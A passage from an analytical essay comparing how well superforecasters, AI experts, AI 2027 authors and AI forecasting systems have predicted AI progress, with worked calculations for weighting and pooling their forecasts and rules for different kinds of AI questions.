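One reading of this evidence is that long-run questions need theory. Base rates work when there are many similar cases, and there has never been an AI more capable than people. Superforecasters have also proven their skill only over much shorter periods. Questions in the Good Judgment project's forecasts were open for an average of 214 days, and a forecast made in 2023 about 2100 looks about 130 times as far ahead. Knowledge of a subject may also help over long periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which Tetlock and colleagues (2023) found that experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on at least some kinds of question. But the experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two, and there are many more past cases to learn from for slow changes in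 world politics than for AI.

The opposite reading is that theory is least reliable on long-run questions, because nothing corrects a mistake along the way. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in sequence. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the total is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 3%. A moderate difference at each step produces a tenfold difference at the end, and forecasters may get feedback only on the first step or two. Concerned participants answered that survival also requires many things to go right. Counting the steps can't settle the disagreement, because each side can describe the outcome it considers unlikely as a long chain of steps.

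A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if careful people with good records spend weeks on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably not strong enough to justify high confidence. Another commenter replied that the researchers had chosen these people for their scepticism, and that several members of the concerned group had equally good records. The first commenter pointed out that the original tournament's superforecasters had not been persuaded either, though they had spread their time over dozens of questions. The first commenter's argument counts somewhat against a confident prediction of catastrophe, but it also counts against the sceptics' confidence, since their arguments failed to convince the concerned group.

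Short-run accuracy seems to support the early steps of these theories more than the late ones. The theories have now made enough correct predictions about the pace of research that someone who expects slow progress has reason to take them seriously on that subject. None of those predictions tested whether an AI that outperformed every researcher would want to harm people, or whether people could stop it.

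## How much weight to give each source

Forecasters now have long enough records on the pace of AI for people to argue about how much trust each group has earned. In a 2026 online discussion, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, took the extreme position that learning what superforecasters think about AI progress or AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind.

### Larsen's case against deferring

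Larsen accepts four main reasons for deferring to someone. The person may have a good record on the exact subject of the question, or work in a field, such as mathematics, that selects strongly for correct beliefs. They may consistently make sound arguments, or be honest and much more intelligent than you. He thinks none of these reasons applies to superforecasters on AI.

His main complaint is that superforecasters have repeatedly and badly underestimated benchmark scores. He also sees little sign that skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to machine learning. He noticed that the people he recognised near the top of AI Digest's survey for 2025 were specialists in AI risk, but admitted that this was a biased sample and that he didn't know whether any superforecasters had entered.

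Larsen is right about the benchmark forecasts that superforecasters made from 2022 to 2025. He expected critics to object that test scores are a poor guide to AI's effects in the world. He guessed that superforecasters would have misjudged revenue too, though he knew of no systematic forecasts. Todd has since collected revenue forecasts that support Larsen's guess. But the AI Digest respondents, whose outlook is closer to Larsen's, also badly underestimated revenue, so the error was not unique to superforecasters.

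Larsen's standard is also stricter than he seems to notice. If only a record in the exact subject counts, people who forecast benchmark scores well have earned trust only on benchmark scores. Nobody has a record on whether AI will escape human control, so his standard gives no more reason to defer to him on that question than to a superforecaster.

Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. He gives less credit to fields such as philosophy and sociology, where checking is harder, and thinks superforecasters are selected far less rigorously than mathematicians. That seems right, but tournaments did at least select superforecasters for accuracy, whereas theorists of AI mostly become prominent by persuading readers.

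Larsen bases his view of the quality of superforecasters' arguments on conversations with a few of them. He found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about AI, and they mainly offered arguments such as the low base rate of extinction from new technology. A former Metaculus employee who had talked to many professional forecasters reported that they were often almost entirely unaware of the arguments about AI risk and had no interest in them. Both accounts come from people who already disagreed with the forecasters. They also fit poorly with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics learned the other side's arguments but remained unconvinced. Good Judgment has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, so readers can judge some of the reasoning for themselves.

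As for intelligence, Larsen compares deferring to superforecasters with deferring to someone who got a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. He is probably right, but this doesn't matter much, because the usual argument for deferring to superforecasters is based on their measured accuracy.

Larsen also thinks people should defer less in general, because a group learns more when each member forms their own view. That is a good reason for forecasters to publish an estimate before looking at anyone else's, but it doesn't help a reader who has to choose a number to plan with.

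### Subject matter and time span

Superforecasters proved their skill on questions that resolved within months, and many people conclude that they should be trusted only on short-term questions. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks time span matters less than how specialised and complex the subject is. Choosing the best chess move is a forecasting problem with a short horizon, but nobody would ask a superforecaster instead of a chess player. Deciding whether to fund an organisation also involves forecasting, and Lifland expects experienced grantmakers to do it much better than superforecasters. He places questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess and says he doesn't know where long-run AI questions belong.

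The 2022 tournament gives his view some support. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. Both groups forecast over the same two or three years, so the difference on AI could be due to subject matter but not to time span.

But knowing the subject doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either, since in 2021 Steinhardt expected less progress on MATH than the generalists did. Superforecasters can also learn, and by spring 2026 those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were slightly more accurate than the experts about time horizons.

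Lifland also doubts that the superforecaster label means much. He guesses, very roughly, that 30% to 60% of people who work full-time on AI safety would earn it if they put in the time. Few people ever make the hundred or so forecasts required. Nobody has tested his guess. If he is right, superforecasters have real skill, but many people without the label may have it too.

### The best reply to Larsen

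One reader, who favours deferring to superforecasters, pointed out that predicting AI's effects requires knowledge of regulation, the technology itself and how technologies spread. Nobody has a proven record in all three. Where nobody can check the answers, a theorist's model also deserves less trust, so averaging several partly independent opinions should work better than relying on one.

The reader therefore proposed starting from the superforecasters' numbers and moving weight towards people with better records on AI, among whom they included Larsen, Lifland and Kokotajlo. They added that being right on some questions doesn't justify large moves towards someone's whole worldview, and they wanted someone to work out how large the move should be.

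Most of this is sound, but starting with most of the weight on superforecasters is doubtful. In the fairest comparison with intelligence analysts, superforecasting methods had an advantage of about 10%, which was not statistically significant. That is a reason to include superforecasters in an average, but not to favor them so heavily from the start.

The reader also accused Larsen of partly circular reasoning for using his own views about AI to dismiss people who disagree with them. Larsen replied that one good reason to defer to people is that their arguments seem correct, and he was only saying that superforecasters had not given him that reason. He had written earlier that strong arguments make base rates, such as the rarity of extinction, obsolete. He now said that the important step is choosing the right base rate, because AI is more like a new species than a normal technology.

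Larsen is right that people can only judge an argument using their own judgement, but a sceptic could therefore find Larsen's arguments weak and ignore him with equal justification. If superforecasters' arguments seem bad to Larsen, he has one less reason to defer to them, but he still has to give their forecasts whatever weight their record justifies. His comparison with a new species can't show that superforecasters chose the wrong reference class, because the two sides disagree about whether that comparison is apt. Readers can avoid this circularity only by comparing forecasts that both sides made of the same events before the outcomes were known.

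### The weight of four results

The tournament's AI questions meet that condition, since superforecasters and experts answered them in the same months. The experts' probability for each result was higher than the superforecasters', by a factor of about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the olympiad gold medal.

If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of 65 to 1. If they were one surprise that appeared four times, only the typical ratio should count. That is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, which gives odds of about 2.8 to 1. Between these two cases, four results worth n independent ones give odds of about 2.8ⁿ to 1, or 5.3 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5.

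The results probably represent somewhat more than one independent surprise, though nobody can measure the number well from so few rounds. It is reasonable to count them as one because most AI abilities improve together, so forecasters may have made a single mistake about the years since 2022 and may do better from now on. Chance could also explain some of the error, since events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. But superforecasters who had seen that surprise gave low forecasts again in 2025, which suggests more than bad luck.

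The benchmark ratios also overstate the experts' advantage, because they appear to compare the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. By that measure, someone who was certain that every score would reach 100% would have beaten both groups. A stricter comparison uses the probability each group gave to scores close to the result. If the two groups' forecasts for MATH were bell curves of equal width, the ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 1.8. The same adjustment to all three benchmarks would cut the product of the four ratios from 65 to about 21, and their geometric mean from 2.8 to 2.1.

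A reader could therefore reasonably give the experts two to five times as much weight as superforecasters on questions like these. Any estimate more exact than "about three" would be false precision. The figure applies only to the experts who joined this tournament, some of whom may have known unpublished results.

### What the weights do to a forecast

Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The question is still open. If a reader thinks one group is reasoning correctly but isn't sure which, the natural forecast is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each group is to be right. Odds of 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favor give them 74% of the weight (2.8/3.8), for a forecast of 0.74 × 9% + 0.26 × 1%, or 6.9%.

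| How to count the four results | Odds in the experts' favour | Pooled forecast, starting from equal weights | Pooled forecast, starting at 4 to 1 for superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1 to 1 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| As one shared surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 5.3 to 1 | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| As independent | 65 to 1 | 8.9% | 8.5% |

Larsen's conclusion that superforecasters' views should hardly matter follows only in the bottom row, where including them lowers the experts' 9% forecast by at most half a percentage point. In the other rows that use the results, including them lowers the forecast by 1.3 to 4.7 points. His conclusion therefore depends on the four results being nearly independent, which they were not.

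The method of averaging matters about as much as the weights. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. With equal weights, that method combines forecasts of 1% and 9% into about 3%, while a simple average gives 5%.

If the reader uses all 38 resolved questions, the experts get almost no extra weight and the pooled forecast stays at about 5%, because the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups nearly equal overall. That finding is compatible with a large expert advantage on AI. An advantage of one standard deviation on the four AI questions would raise the experts' average over all 38 by only 0.11 standard deviations, less than the gap of 0.18 between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament.

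### Comparing the cases

| Questions | What came closest | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | No forecast on record | The contest's median was 38 points too low |
| MATH and MMLU scores, June 2023 | Metaculus users, then Steinhardt | Only two questions, soon after a large surprise |
| AI questions in the 2022 tournament | Domain experts | They gave the results an average chance of 25% |
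| Hydrogen cost and carbon capture, 2024 | Superforecasters | Their median for carbon capture was 32 times too high |
| Time horizons, 2025 to early 2026 | The trend since 2023 or 2024 | Most people preferred the slower long-run trend |
| AI replacing workers by 2025 | Sceptics and most forecasters | Most of these were easy predictions |

Extrapolating trends worked best where people had measured the same thing for several years, as with time horizons. It was little use for predicting MATH scores in 2021, when the benchmark was new. Even with time horizons, the best reason for extending the faster recent trend was a causal argument based on the new use of reinforcement learning.

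Forecasts based on causal reasoning were more accurate about what would happen than about how fast. Todd argued in March 2025 that four drivers of progress would keep working until 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better software around them. All four have kept working so far, but several of his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. Marcus's theory was also weak on timing. Steinhardt's total for MATH was nearly correct despite errors about the separate causes, so an accurate number is only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

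Pooling forecasts helped most when people made different mistakes, as they did in much of the tournament. But adding more forecasters doesn't always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest between AI forecasting systems and people, a team of the ten best systems did about as well as the professionals, while a team of all 274 did much worse.

All groups made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that even the AI Digest enthusiasts' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, and nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. Reweighting can't correct an error that every group shares, because a weighted average always lies between the forecasts that go into it. On the tournament's AI questions, no weighting of the two groups would have given the actual outcomes an average probability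 above 25%.

The other problem is that people mostly hear about forecasters after they have been right. Suppose that in 2021 ten theorists had each published a different prediction for the speed of AI progress. One of them would look impressive today whatever had happened. That person's success would show which speed was correct, but not that they had any special skill.

To separate skill from luck, Tetlock's team checked whether the best forecasters of one year stayed accurate in the next. The same check is possible for Kokotajlo, who became well known for his 2021 story and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Events have moved at roughly 65% to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, depending on when and how his team measured progress. His second forecast has therefore held up fairly well, although it was too fast. Yudkowsky won one bet on AI progress and has no comparable second result.

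### AI systems as forecasters

A reader can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark, which mixes questions about data series with questions from prediction sites.

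Metaculus has compared AI systems with its own professional forecasters on live questions. Its score, at least on yes-or-no questions, is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they gave the outcome about 22% more probability than the AI systems did. *FutureEval Spring Results* put their lead at 1.25 points in early 2026, and Wilson put it at 0.26 points that summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant.

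These results show that the systems are close to skilled people, but not that they are equal. The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but independent evidence partly supports its concern about copying. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds such systems, thinks the best ones are now close to human performance. A year earlier, he wrote that they couldn't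 compete.

None of these comparisons gives a separate result for AI progress. Metaculus included AI among 17 categories, but its examples concern company news, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public. The little evidence available suggests that AI systems make the same error as human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution, which has not yet been validated.

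Asking a system to adopt a different worldview doesn't seem to help. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that a system told to assume fast progress raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that worldview implies for each one.

### Rules for different questions

The recent trend is a good starting point for forecasting next year's score on a benchmark, as long as the forecaster extends the odds of success and not the percentage. Suppose the best score rose from 5% to 20% in a year. The odds rose 4.75-fold, from 1:19 to 1:4, and another such increase would bring the score to 54%. Adding another 15 percentage points would give only 35%.

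The upper end of the range should still be well above the trend. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. The same calculation gives 60% for the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 94% by September. After extending the trend, a reader can adjust towards other people's forecasts, giving AI experts about three times as much weight as superforecasters. The weights should be closer to equal if the superforecasters have been following AI closely, as those on the 2026 panel have.

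Trends are less useful for forecasting the first time AI does something, such as winning a gold medal or proving a famous conjecture. Someone who knows how the test works may have useful evidence, as the former olympiad jury member did about the IMO. Very low probabilities are risky for these forecasts. Raising a forecast from 5% to 15% improves the logarithmic score by 1.10 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.11 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score if more than about 9% of such events happen. But this doesn't justify giving 15% to every bold claim, because many fail, such as Musk's prediction about AI surpassing any individual human.

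Questions about jobs, economic growth or new infrastructure depend on many people and organisations changing what they do. For these questions, it makes sense to start by assuming slow change, which has held so far for GDP and employment, and to give superforecasters at least as much weight as experts. AI companies' revenue is an exception, because their recent growth is a better starting point than the usual growth of large firms.

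Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is a poor basis for weighting forecasts of catastrophe. The choice between superforecasters and experts also matters less than people might expect. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Weighting them equally gives 1.7%, and weighting the experts 2.8 to 1 gives 2.3%. The gap was much wider in the adversarial collaboration, where the two sides' final medians for existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%.
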